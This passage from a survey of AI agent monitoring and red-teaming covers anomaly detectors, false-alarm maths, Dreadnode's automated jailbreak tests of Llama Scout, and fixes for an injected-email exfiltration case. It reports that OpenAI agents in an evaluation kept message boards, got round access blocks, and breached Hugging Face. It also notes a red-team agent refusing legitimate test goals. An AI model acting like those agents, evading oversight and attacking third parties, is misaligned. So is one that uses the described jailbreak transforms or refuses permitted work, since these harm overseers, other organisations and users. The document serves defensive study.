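TraceAegis caught many more anomalies with both models. It also raised more false alarms in three of the four comparisons, and its false positive rate ranged from 3.3% to 7.7%.

In purchasing, the structural check was the more dependable of the two. With each of five models, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs whose actions came in an unfamiliar order. When the order of actions was familiar, it caught 130 of 150 runs with either of the models in the table but only 64 with the smallest model, Gemma 3 27B. A small model may therefore be good enough for an agent whose likely failures change the order of its actions, but not for one that makes the usual calls with the wrong content.

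The levels contribute most to these results. Removing them from the clinic detector cut its accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B from 94.7% to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing. Without levels, the language model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into a single muddled rule. Removing the content rules instead reduced accuracy only to 88.8%. That version still caught 92% of the anomalies, which is surprising because half of all the anomalies have a familiar order. Some other part of the system must still have been comparing content.

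The researchers also ran a red-teaming exercise at a technology company, on an agent that searches code for vulnerabilities. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 runs in which they had changed the usual order of the agent's steps, for instance by making it write its report before verifying the results. This is good evidence that the method works on a production system, but the paper gives no false positive rate for the exercise, so it is unclear how many alarms the company's staff would have to read.

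All three agents follow a fairly fixed workflow. A general programming agent has many more acceptable ways to complete a task, so its normal runs would have fewer stable patterns.

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) shows how much detection results can depend on the choice of features and test data. Zavrak trained classifiers on labelled attacks and measured them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal run. Guessing gives 0.5. With only structural features, such as tool names and response length, the AUROC was about 0.64. With features that captured the meaning of the inputs and outputs, it exceeded 0.89.

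On a random split of Zavrak's data, the structural classifier scored much higher, with an AUROC of 0.898, because training and test runs shared tasks and the classifier could memorise which tools belong to which task. TraceAegis was also tested on the same workflows it learned from. That is realistic for an agent that always does the same job, but it doesn't show how well TraceAegis would work on new kinds of task.

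### Detecting anomalies in a model's activations

Tool-call records show only what an agent did. A developer with access to the model can also check its activations for anomalies, which may appear even when the output looks normal. Researchers call this *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested this kind of detection on models trained to behave in two ways. The model was supposed to answer as well as it could when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to apply a faulty rule of thumb when the name came from another group, such as Bob. The detector was given only examples with names from Alice's group and had to flag when the model switched to the faulty behaviour.

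The researchers trained the detectors on easy questions with four Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with different names from both groups. One of the main scores was the *Mahalanobis distance*,

*D* = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

where *x* is the list of activations for a new prompt, μ is the average over the normal prompts and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. A departure counts for more if it is in a direction in which normal activations hardly change.

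The table shows the AUROC for several tasks, averaged over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic, where the best detectors were often perfect. On most other tasks with Llama, the detectors' average performance was close to guessing. In a few cases, Llama had never learned the faulty behaviour, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned the behaviour for city populations and sentiment, but most detectors missed it. No detector worked on every model and task.

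Using several detectors at once may not help much. Across datasets, two scores based on the same activations had a correlation of 0.97, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Detectors that measured the effect of changing parts of the network were more independent, but simply combining them with the others brought no improvement.

A detector can also react to the wrong difference. Detection was easier on most tasks in the original version of the data, which used only the names Alice and Bob, and some of that apparent success probably came from detectors reacting to an unfamiliar name. Even in the harder version, detectors often did about as well on questions where both modes lead to the same answer, so they were detecting the mode rather than the error. This could be useful as an early warning but would produce alarms over correct answers.

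Naagarajan and Streif had more success with activations from agents. Their agents handled airline and retail requests from simulated customers, and a run counted as a failure if the company's database ended in the wrong state. Many runs failed silently, with the agent giving up with a polite message and no error.

Their detector uses the activations just before each action. It subtracts each activation's average over trusted runs and divides by the standard deviation, then takes the root mean square of the results as the step's score. A run's score is the highest of its step scores. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score does not account for how activations vary together. That loses information but makes the method practical with few examples. For a model with 4,096 activations per step, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the researchers had only 64 trusted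 runs.

The AUROC of the activations was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for the length of the transcript and 0.551 for the similarity of its text to trusted runs. A judge model that read the transcripts scored 0.433, no better than chance, partly because successful runs can end with the same polite message as failures. In a larger set of runs, when the researchers kept only failures without any tool error, the AUROC of the activations was 0.624, so failures without tool errors are harder to detect. The study concerns unfinished tasks, and an agent that completes a harmful task may have quite different activations.

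### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that does well in a red-team test can be almost unusable in deployment, simply because unsafe runs are rarer there. Suppose it catches 95% of unsafe runs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 runs.

| | Red-team test, 30% unsafe | Ordinary use, 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs | 30,000 | 100 |
| Unsafe runs flagged | 28,500 | 95 |
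| Safe runs flagged | 700 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 97.6% | 8.7% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In ordinary use there are so many safe runs that 1% of them far outnumber the unsafe ones. If *b* is the share of runs that are unsafe (the *base rate*), *t* the share of unsafe runs the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

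*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

TraceAegis would also raise mostly false alarms if abnormal runs were rare. In the clinic tests with DeepSeek-V3, 96.7% of its alarms were correct, but half of the runs were abnormal. With the same error rates, only about 2.8% of its alarms would be correct if 0.1% of runs were abnormal. Naagarajan and Streif calculate the share of correct alarms for a detector that combines activations with other signals. It catches 63% of failures at a false positive rate of 10%, so a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

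Researchers often report results on balanced test sets, which hide the effect of a low base rate. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.94 on such sets. A detector with 90% precision and 90% recall on a balanced set flags 10% of normal runs. At a base rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

The most direct remedy is to raise the alarm threshold. At a base rate of 0.1%, half of the alarms are correct only if the detector is about 1,000 times as likely to flag an unsafe run as a safe one. For the detector in the table, the ratio is 95. If it still caught 95% of unsafe runs, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to below 0.1%.

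In practice, a higher threshold also misses more unsafe runs. Suppose a stricter setting catches 70% of unsafe runs and flags 0.05% of safe ones. In 100,000 runs of ordinary use, it raises about 120 alarms, of which 70 are correct. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewers need 20 hours instead of 182, but the detector misses 30 unsafe runs instead of 5. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm those runs cause. An owner might accept it for clumsy purchases but not for leaks of medical records.

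The owner can also set two thresholds. They could stop the agent immediately if a run scores above the higher one, and send runs that score between the two to reviewers, highest first. Naagarajan and Streif likewise recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review, not to replace the reviewers.

A second check can remove many false alarms before anyone reads them. Suppose a judge model examines each of the 1,094 alarms in the table and keeps 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the false ones. About 135 alarms would remain, and 63% of them would be correct, provided the judge and the detector don't make the same mistakes.

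Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. With 64 trusted runs, a single false alarm is a rate of 1.6%. A rate of 0.05% means one false alarm in 2,000 normal runs on average, so a developer needs many thousands of normal runs to set such a threshold reliably. These have to come from records of ordinary use, because most runs in a red-team test are attempts to cause trouble.

### Unusual but harmless, normal but harmful

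Even a perfect anomaly detector would flag harmless behaviour. *TrajAD* (2026), for example, counts redundant actions as anomalies. An agent that opens the same file five times wastes money but doesn't necessarily endanger anyone.

The best approach is to treat an anomaly as a reason to investigate and to judge its harm separately. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a system that does this for tools whose behaviour changes over time. A language model rates each change from 1 to 5 and is instructed that a change alone is not malicious. Only changes that contradict the tool's description or have risky side effects should get a high rating. For example, a tool that contacts a new web address may just have been updated, but a calendar tool that starts reading sensitive files should get a high rating.

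Anomaly detection loses part of its advantage when a second stage judges whether the flagged cases are harmful. The detector can find cases nobody has described, but the second stage depends on some definition of harm, and a new kind of harm may not fit it.

Anomaly detection can also miss a failure that is part of the normal record. If an assistant has always sent customers' full addresses to a delivery company that needs only the postcode, every run looks normal. TraceAegis is particularly vulnerable to this because new runs can add patterns to its profile but never remove them. A single attack among the recorded runs could make it accept the same sequence from then on.

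Naagarajan and Streif tested a milder version of the problem by adding failed runs to their trusted set. When failures made up 30% of the set, the activation detector's AUROC hardly changed (0.842 before and 0.849 after), while the text detector's fell from 0.857 to 0.753. According to them, the activation detector was stable because most steps in a failed run are normal and barely affect the averages. An attack that recurs at the same step in many runs could have a larger effect.

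Selecting trusted runs carefully helps, but it can't remove a failure that nobody recognises. A better safeguard is to combine the learned baseline with rules from another source. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a monitor that starts from the system's specifications, including each agent's role and the tools it may use. A rule that the delivery company may receive only postcodes would catch the assistant's oversharing, however often it had happened before. SentinelAgent also uses a library of attack patterns, so it depends more on existing knowledge of failures than TraceAegis does.

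### When normal behaviour changes

A new version of a model may plan differently, call tools in another order or write longer answers. A baseline learned from the old version then produces false alarms, possibly on every run. If the developer learns a new baseline from the new version's behaviour, the detector will treat any fault that came with the update as normal.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends repeating the same scenarios to find out how much behaviour normally varies. It also describes monitors that compare recent behaviour with a baseline that adapts over time. Adapting the baseline reduces false alarms but can hide a slow change. If an agent sends slightly more data to an outside service each week and the baseline rises with it, no single week looks unusual.

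Recalibration works in a simple case. Naagarajan and Streif changed an agent's sampling settings to make its output more random. The AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old baseline and recovered to 0.814 with a new one. This is a much smaller change than replacing the model, and they acknowledge that their baseline does not carry over to a different agent. Activations have no fixed meaning across models, so an activation detector has to be fitted again from scratch after a replacement. Tool-call rules may stay useful for longer, since the tools often stay the same.

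A sensible procedure is to run a fixed set of tasks on both the old and new versions of the agent before each update. A person reviews the differences and approves the new baseline only if the differences are harmless. The developer can also keep the baseline from an earlier approved version and compare new versions with it, to detect small changes that accumulate over several updates. The comparison takes work with every release but may reveal faults before users encounter them.

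### Harm from ordinary steps

An agent may read a confidential file in one step and send an email in another. Both steps can be routine, but together they can leak the file. A detector that examines each step separately has little chance of detecting the leak.

In *SafetyDrift* (2026), a monitor that searched individual steps for dangerous patterns caught 44.7% of the runs that ended in a violation, often too late to prevent it. A judge model without context caught 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. With three steps of context, it caught 57.9% but wrongly flagged 47.1% of the safe runs, so more context does not help by itself.

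The paper's own monitor uses a *Markov model*, which estimates the probability of each possible next state from the current state of a run. The monitor can use these estimates to calculate the probability of a violation within the next few steps and raise an alarm before one occurs. At suitable thresholds, it caught more than 90% of violations with a false positive rate below 15%. This is a large improvement, but at a base rate of 0.1% and a false positive rate of 15%, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The monitor also requires a definition of a violation, so it isn't a pure anomaly detector.

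The best way to address this difficulty is to judge whole sequences, which TraceAegis partly does. Its execution units preserve the order of dependent steps, which is how it detected reports that came before verification. But it splits a run wherever tools share a level. If reading a customer's file and sending an email are both normal after the same earlier step, TraceAegis puts them in separate units and may accept both. A more complete detector would also track where data goes, for example by checking whether the email contains text from the file.

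Zavrak's classifiers examine a session only after it has ended, so they can support an investigation but can't stop a leak. A monitor that acts during the run has to judge from less of the sequence, and each false alarm may interrupt legitimate work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the earlier events from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. Together with other accounts, it shows how long the warning signs lasted:

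- **8 May:** An agent in training discovers that it can leave files on an internal server. Over the following days, other agents begin to exchange messages there.
- **Later in May:** People at OpenAI notice the activity and block the access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. Agents find other ways around the restrictions in May and June.
- **4 July:** The agents' activity overloads the server and causes an outage. OpenAI deletes the messages and repairs the server. The people in charge of the response do not know about the message board or what it means.
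- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face and remain there for about two and a half days.
- **16 July:** The breach becomes public.
- **20 July:** OpenAI establishes that its own agents were probably responsible.

Attribution therefore came four days after the public disclosure, a week after the attack ended, and at least seven weeks after people at OpenAI first noticed related behaviour.

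The delay occurred despite plentiful records. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its logs (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach*, 2026), but the evidence was split between two organisations. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it with certain credentials, and had revoked them. OpenAI's investigation found that its agents had obtained credentials, and OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison, OpenAI learned from Hugging Face's reply that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

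Anomaly detection would have been difficult here for several reasons. By June, agents had been exchanging messages for weeks, so a baseline from that month would have included the messages as normal. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation are assigned to probe systems for weaknesses, so unusual commands alone would be poor evidence of trouble. Traffic to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated is much better evidence, and a rule is enough to detect it.

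People also noticed anomalies without recognising their significance. Those who dealt with the outage lacked the context to connect it to the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the breach primarily as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An alarm that linked the outage to the agents' transcripts might have suggested that interpretation, which a numerical score would not have done.

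OpenAI has since said that the monitoring system it uses for deployed models, which reads their written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach (quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*). OpenAI was not running that system on these evaluations.

The claim is plausible, since the agents' activity was extensive and they discussed it openly in their messages. However, it concerns a single incident that OpenAI already knew about. Whether the security team would have acted in time also depends on how many false alarms the system would have raised on OpenAI's other evaluations, many of which ask agents to attack something.

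## Dreadnode's test of Llama Scout: from findings to recommended fixes

After a detector flags a run, someone has to decide what to change. The AI security company Dreadnode has built a system that automates nearly all the work before that decision. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) describes an agent that plans and runs a red-team test at an operator's request, scores the results and writes a report. The paper includes a case study on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta.

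### From a stated goal to a report

Tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak already offer large collections of attacks, but testers have to configure and combine them, often in code. Dreadnode's agent takes over this work:

1. The operator states a goal in plain English, for example to find out whether the target will write malware.
2. The agent selects attacks from a library of more than 45. It can also apply some of more than 450 *transforms*, which alter a prompt before the target receives it, for instance by encoding it, translating it or turning it into a role-play.
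3. The agent writes a Python script and runs it. An attacker model revises the prompt after each reply, and a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how completely the target complied.
4. The agent uploads the results to Dreadnode's platform, which adds a severity class and labels to each one and links it to the full conversation.
5. The operator reads the report and can ask for another round, such as the same goals with attacks that escalate over several turns. The agent remembers the target and the earlier results.

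Another tester can inspect and rerun the script, but the results may differ, as they did when the AutoRISE researchers sent their successful prompts a second time.

In the case study, the operator wrote no code and gave the agent 68 goals, each about either harmful content or fairness and bias. The agent used three types of attack: two generate many versions of a prompt and drop the weak ones, and the third begins with harmless questions and escalates. It ran these both on their own and combined with four transforms. In about three hours it completed 674 attacks, averaging 11 trials each, and reported a success rate of about 85%.

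### What the 85% counts

The judge's verdicts give a lower figure:

| Verdict | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

The 85% success rate is the platform's 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks. Of those findings, 232 were critical, 141 high, 48 medium and 152 low severity. But the target complied fully or partly in only 421 attacks, so at least 152 findings were refusals. That matches the number of low-severity findings, so those were probably all refusals. Without the refusals, the success rate is 62.5%.

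The rates for the individual attacks don't fit the overall rate of 85% either. Two are 100% and the third is 96%, so no average of them can be 85%. They may be the share of goals that an attack achieved at least once, which again can't be compared with a rate per attack.

Comparisons between transforms need similar caution. Attacks succeeded every time with the two transforms that gave the model a persona or a role, compared with 80% of the time with no transform and 75% with an encoded prompt. But the agent ran at most 674 of the 1,020 possible combinations of 68 goals, three attacks and five settings. If it left out more of the difficult goals for some transforms than for others, part of the difference in success rates comes from the goals. Still, the 80% success rate without a transform suggests that the target's weakness doesn't depend on any particular transform.

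Moonshot's Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. As in Wei and colleagues' system, the attacker may favour replies that the judge tends to misread, and using one model for both jobs adds to that risk. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that judge models can overestimate severity or score a partial answer as a full jailbreak.

### What the test left out

Llama Scout is a mid-size model from April 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* cautions that the result provides little evidence about current frontier models. The agent used three of its more than 45 attacks, and testing the whole library would take days. The paper has no measured baseline for its claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, because nobody tested the same target by hand. The researchers also did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.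 Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long-term planning, elaborate social engineering and new combinations of exploits.

The agent can also limit a test. Dheekonda reported cases in which the model directing the work refused to write a legitimate test because it classified the operator's goal as harmful. Highly aligned models refuse sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons, which he gave as the reason for using Kimi. Safety training may therefore leave the most dangerous subjects untested. If the agent refuses 20 of an operator's 100 goals and the target resists the other 80, the report should list the 20 as untested. Otherwise, an attack success rate of zero would suggest that the target had resisted all 100.

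Dheekonda also confirmed that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before the paper appeared, which prints harmful outputs word for word. He described the work as a research demonstration meant to raise awareness. He has not checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks. Coordinated disclosure would have given Meta a chance to respond before the outputs became public. It might also have shown what Meta would change and whether the change would work, which the study does not cover.

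### Severity classes and human review

Dreadnode's platform sorts goals into 15 categories and assigns each a highest possible severity. For a credential leak or the misuse of a tool it is critical, and for bias or a breach of content policy it is high. The judge's score then determines the class:

| Score | Severity |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | The category's highest severity |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | One level lower |
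| 0.5 to 0.7 | Medium |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Low |
| Below 0.3 | For information only |

A credential leak with a score of 0.91 is therefore critical, and one with 0.89 is high. Given how unreliable judges are, a difference of 0.02 shouldn't determine what an owner fixes first.

A larger problem is that neither the category nor the score depends on where the model is used. If an assistant uploads a file, the harm depends on whether the file is a public brochure or the payroll. *AI security testing*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), recommends assessing harm from agents by how much they can do without supervision and whether the effects persist across sessions, can spread to other agents and can be reversed. For harmful text, it recommends considering how easily users could find the material elsewhere.

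Human review can correct some of this. On Dreadnode's platform, an operator can change the verdict or severity of any finding and record the reason, and the platform then recalculates all its statistics. If a reviewer reclassified the 152 refusals as failed attacks, the reported success rate would fall from 85% to 62.5%.

Reviewing the findings by hand would take much longer than running the attacks did. At ten minutes per finding, one person would need about 95 hours for all 573, or 39 hours for the critical ones alone. The case study doesn't report how many findings a person reviewed. Help Net Security expects triage to become the scarce skill, which means deciding whether to fix each finding, accept it as a known risk or dismiss it as a scoring error.

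### Labels from OWASP, MITRE and NIST

The platform also labels each finding automatically, mostly from three sources:

- OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks such as prompt injection and *excessive agency*, which means that an agent can do more than its task requires.
- ATLAS, a knowledge base run by the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues the techniques of people who attack AI systems, along with mitigations.
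- The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, describes what organisations should do to identify, measure and manage risks.

These labels let an owner count similar findings across several products, show an auditor what a test covered, and look up existing advice.

The labels are a poor guide to the cause of a finding, however, because the software assigns them by goal category and attack type. The paper lists five labels for the case-study findings: prompt injection from OWASP, direct prompt injection and jailbreak from ATLAS, an item on measuring risk from NIST, and input manipulation from a Google framework. These findings include a ransomware program, instructions for self-harm and a job advertisement in gendered language. Four of the labels describe how the attack succeeded. The NIST label refers to the organisation's duty to measure risks, so it would apply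 equally to a test that found nothing.

Labels also change. OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 in August. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), excessive agency moved from sixth place to third, and sixth place went to *unbounded consumption*, in which an attacker runs up the owner's computing costs. Someone who looks up an old report's "number 6" in the new edition would find advice on spending caps instead of permissions. ATLAS now has a new release every month, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). A finding should therefore record the edition of each label.

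### Why a label is not yet a fix

For some older software flaws, identifying the type of flaw almost determines the fix. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers prevent this with *parameterised queries*, which send the command and the data to the database separately. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because instructions and data reach a model together. ReversingLabs quotes Jason Soroko, of the security company Sectigo, who concludes that every mitigation makes an attack less likely to succeed but none reduces the probability to zero. Identifying a flaw as prompt injection therefore doesn't determine which partial measures the owner should choose.

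The email assistant from the earlier example obeyed a hidden instruction while summarising messages, and uploaded a confidential file in four of ten runs. This finding fits at least three entries in OWASP's list: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. In ATLAS it fits both indirect prompt injection and exfiltration through an agent's tool. The category a program chooses may affect the fix it recommends, such as a filter for prompt injection or narrower permissions for excessive agency.

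One label can also cover several causes. Citadelo describes an email summariser that can also send messages, which gives it excessive agency for up to three reasons. The summariser may not need to send messages, may be able to send them as any user, and may send them without asking. The owner would fix the first problem by removing the sending function, the second by limiting it to the current user's account, and the third by adding a confirmation step. With only the second fix, an attacker could still send messages in the current user's name.

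Standard advice can also miss a flaw in a particular design. A tester could reasonably label the attack on NVISO's test application a prompt injection and recommend a filter, but the code would still lack a permission check. Finding such a flaw requires access to the application's code or architecture, but a red-team transcript contains only inputs, outputs and tool calls.

### How advice is attached to findings

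OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, includes remediation in the test, with reporting and remediation as the last two of its eight phases. According to a July summary of the draft by NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, testers pair each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, such as a monitoring rule, and add the attack to the automated tests that run whenever the software changes. These measures help an owner notice if the problem returns, but they don't remove its cause, so someone still has to choose a fix.

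ATLAS connects attack techniques to mitigations. In November 2025 it had 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques but only 32 mitigations, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. With so few mitigations, much of the advice has to be general.

MITRE (2026) applied the catalogue to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts across a user's accounts and files. It lists three mitigations for exfiltration through an agent's tool: human approval of the agent's actions, guardrails (filters and similar controls on a model's inputs and outputs), and limits on tool use when the agent is working with untrusted data. For three other techniques, including changes to the agent's own configuration, the entry is "Still Under Investigation". This is more useful than a generic recommendation, because the owner learns that nobody has yet identified a suitable measure.

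Some commercial products generate recommendations from the test results. Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* describes a feature that maps each category of risk to settings for the company's guardrails. For example, if a test finds a prompt-injection risk, the feature recommends switching on protection against prompt injection. It also ranks other measures by effectiveness and ease of implementation. The user then creates the recommended security profiles and attaches them to the system by hand.

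Dreadnode's findings contain a severity class, a score, the evidence, details of the attack, labels and a link to the conversation, but no proposed fix. The platform does export successful prompts as data for adversarial training. A developer who used the case-study findings for training would first need to remove the attacks that Llama Scout refused.

### Four fixes for one injected email

The file theft in the email example depends on three conditions, which McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* attributes to Simon Willison: the agent can read private data, it processes untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them would prevent it. The theft happens because the model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data, and because the application allows an upload that the task doesn't need. A developer could correct both problems.

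**An input filter** checks each email before the model reads it. It is often the quickest fix because the company can buy or install one without changing the model or the rest of the application. It reduces the number of malicious emails that reach the model but corrects neither cause. In adaptive tests, attackers have repeatedly got past filters that stop known attacks. Filters also block legitimate emails. If 1,000 employees each receive 50 emails a day, a false positive rate of 0.2% blocks 100 harmless emails a day, possibly including an urgent order.

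A filter can also check what leaves the system. PromptRiskDB's *Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components*, a third-party copy of an ATLAS entry, includes checks for sensitive information. Here, such a check would inspect the uploaded file. This filter is harder to evade because the attacker can keep rewriting the email but has less control over the file's contents. The attacker might still persuade the agent to encode or summarise the file first.

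**Narrower permissions** address the second cause. The agent needs access to the inbox to summarise email, but it doesn't need the upload tool, so the developer can disable uploads for the rest of a task once the agent has read outside email. The model may still try to follow the hidden instruction, but the upload will fail.

The limit has to suit the task. A common recommendation, which PromptRiskDB also reproduces from ATLAS, is to give an agent's tools the same permissions as the user. This would stop the assistant from opening other people's files but wouldn't prevent the upload here, because the employee is allowed to open the confidential file and to upload documents. The developer also has to enforce the limit in code. OWASP warns that a control written only in the system prompt is not enforced against injection, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security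 control* reports guidance that favours blocking every tool call unless a rule allows it.

The fix also blocks some useful requests. An employee who asks the assistant to save a supplier's attachment to a shared drive would have to do it in a separate step. The developer could preserve this use and still keep the file inside the company by allowing uploads only to the company's own drive.

**User confirmation**, which the application's developer can add, leaves the upload tool available but requires the employee's approval. PromptRiskDB's *Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions* says that extra approvals create work and advises matching them to the consequences of the task. If employees upload 2,000 files a day and 95% go to familiar addresses, requiring approval only for unfamiliar addresses reduces daily requests from 2,000 to 100.

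Employees are also more likely to read each request carefully when there are fewer of them. OWASP recommends testing whether urgent wording or approval fatigue can get a harmful action past the person checking it. If the assistant attempts the upload in 40% of runs and employees approve one in five of these attempts, the file is still uploaded in 8% of runs. The request should name the file and the destination, both taken by the application from the tool call. If the model wrote the request, an attacker could influence what the employee reads.

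**Retraining** addresses the first cause, the model's tendency to obey text in an email, and could protect every application that uses the model. Usually only the model's developer can do it, or an owner who runs an open model and has the necessary data and skill. A company that rents access to a model has to report the finding to the developer and wait for a fix. Retraining may also make the model refuse harmless requests. The next case, PIPETTE, examines how well training on discovered attacks works.

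| Fix | Cause it corrects | Who can apply it | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Neither | The application's owner | Missing legitimate emails |
| Narrower permissions | Unnecessary access to uploads | The application's developer | Some combined tasks need a separate step |
| User confirmation | Uploads without a check | The application's developer | Interruptions |
| Retraining | The model obeys text in data | The model's developer | Possible loss of wanted behaviour |

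For this finding, the company should start with permissions, because they work even when the attacker has fooled the model. This agrees with OWASP's 2026 list, which, according to Citadelo, advises owners to assume when designing systems that injections will succeed. Confirmation is better for uploads that employees regularly need. A filter is worth adding if its false positive rate is low, but installing one isn't enough to close the finding.

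Combining the partial fixes helps, though less than a simple calculation suggests. If a filter misses 20% of malicious emails, the assistant attempts an upload in 40% of the cases the filter misses, and employees approve 20% of those attempts, the file is uploaded in 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.6% of cases. But this treats the three rates as independent, and an email that imitates a routine request from the finance department may get past the filter, the model and the employee.

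Most of the Llama Scout findings have fewer possible fixes. The target wrote harmful text and used no tools, so there is no upload to block or confirm. A company that offers the model in its own product can filter the answers, and Meta can train a more resistant version. But Llama Scout is an open model, so people who have already downloaded it can keep using the old version without any filter.

### Retesting with enough trials

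OWASP recommends retesting the system after a fix and running each test several times, with the same model, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. It also asks testers to report rates instead of a single pass or fail. A clean retest is stronger evidence when it includes more trials.

As before, an attack with success rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*n* of never succeeding in *n* independent trials. The highest rate that a clean retest leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

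*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If no attack succeeds in a set of trials, the true success rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. After 60 such trials, it could be about 5%, and at that rate an attacker who sent 100 such emails would almost certainly obtain a file. After 300 trials, it could still be 1%, and the same attacker would have a 63% chance of obtaining one.

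One success in 300 trials gives an observed rate of 0.33%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. To show that the true rate is below 1%, the company would need about 470 trials with no more than one success.

Trials also have to be independent, because repeating the same email measures only that email's success rate. Suppose that 5% of variants always get past the fix and the rest never do. A company that tests 10 variants 30 times each would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of seeing no successful attacks in 300 trials, and might conclude that the success rate is below 1% when it is 5%. Testing 300 different variants once each would almost certainly reveal at least one that gets through. The new variants should also come from an attacker that can see how the repaired system responds, as earlier cases have shown.

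Such retests are practical for a text model. Running 300 trials for each of the 232 critical findings would take 69,600 trials, or about 27 hours at the speed of Dreadnode's case study. But with so many findings, some faulty fixes would pass by chance. If each of the 232 attacks still worked 1% of the time, about 11 would fail in all 300 trials.

A fix in ordinary code needs a different test. If the application blocks all uploads after the agent has read outside email, the result doesn't depend on what the model writes. OWASP suggests sending prepared tool calls directly to the access control, without the model. One blocked call is good evidence that the fix blocks that exact route, and repeating the call 300 times adds little. The tester should spend the time looking for other routes, such as attaching the file to an email or putting its contents in a web address. Narrower permissions are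 therefore easier to verify than retraining, which is another reason to try them first.

A report on a fix needs one rate for attacks and another for ordinary tasks, so the retest should include legitimate work too. If the assistant completed 190 of 200 ordinary tasks before the fix and 170 afterwards, employees may respond by switching the protection off or using another tool. Reading the 20 new failures can show whether a narrower rule would avoid them.

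### Evidence that recommended fixes work

Neither Dheekonda and colleagues nor MITRE measured how often system owners apply recommended fixes or whether those fixes stop the attacks. Palo Alto Networks describes how its feature produces recommendations but gives no such results. A useful study would follow a set of confirmed findings for several months and record which fixes the owners applied, how long this took, how the repaired systems performed against new attacks and how many legitimate tasks the fixes disrupted.

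Incident records offer some indirect evidence. OWASP's 2026 list draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and Citadelo reports that prompt injection would drop out of the top ten if the ranking used incident counts alone. Experts' votes kept it in first place, and OWASP attributes the low incident count to teams' efforts to defend against it.

That explanation is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it. An injection that leaks customer data may be recorded in a database as a data leak, and a victim who never discovers the hidden instruction can't report it. The records also don't show which fixes each system's owner had applied, so readers can't tell whether a filter worked or no attacker had tried to evade it.

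## PIPETTE: when more successful attacks give a weaker fix

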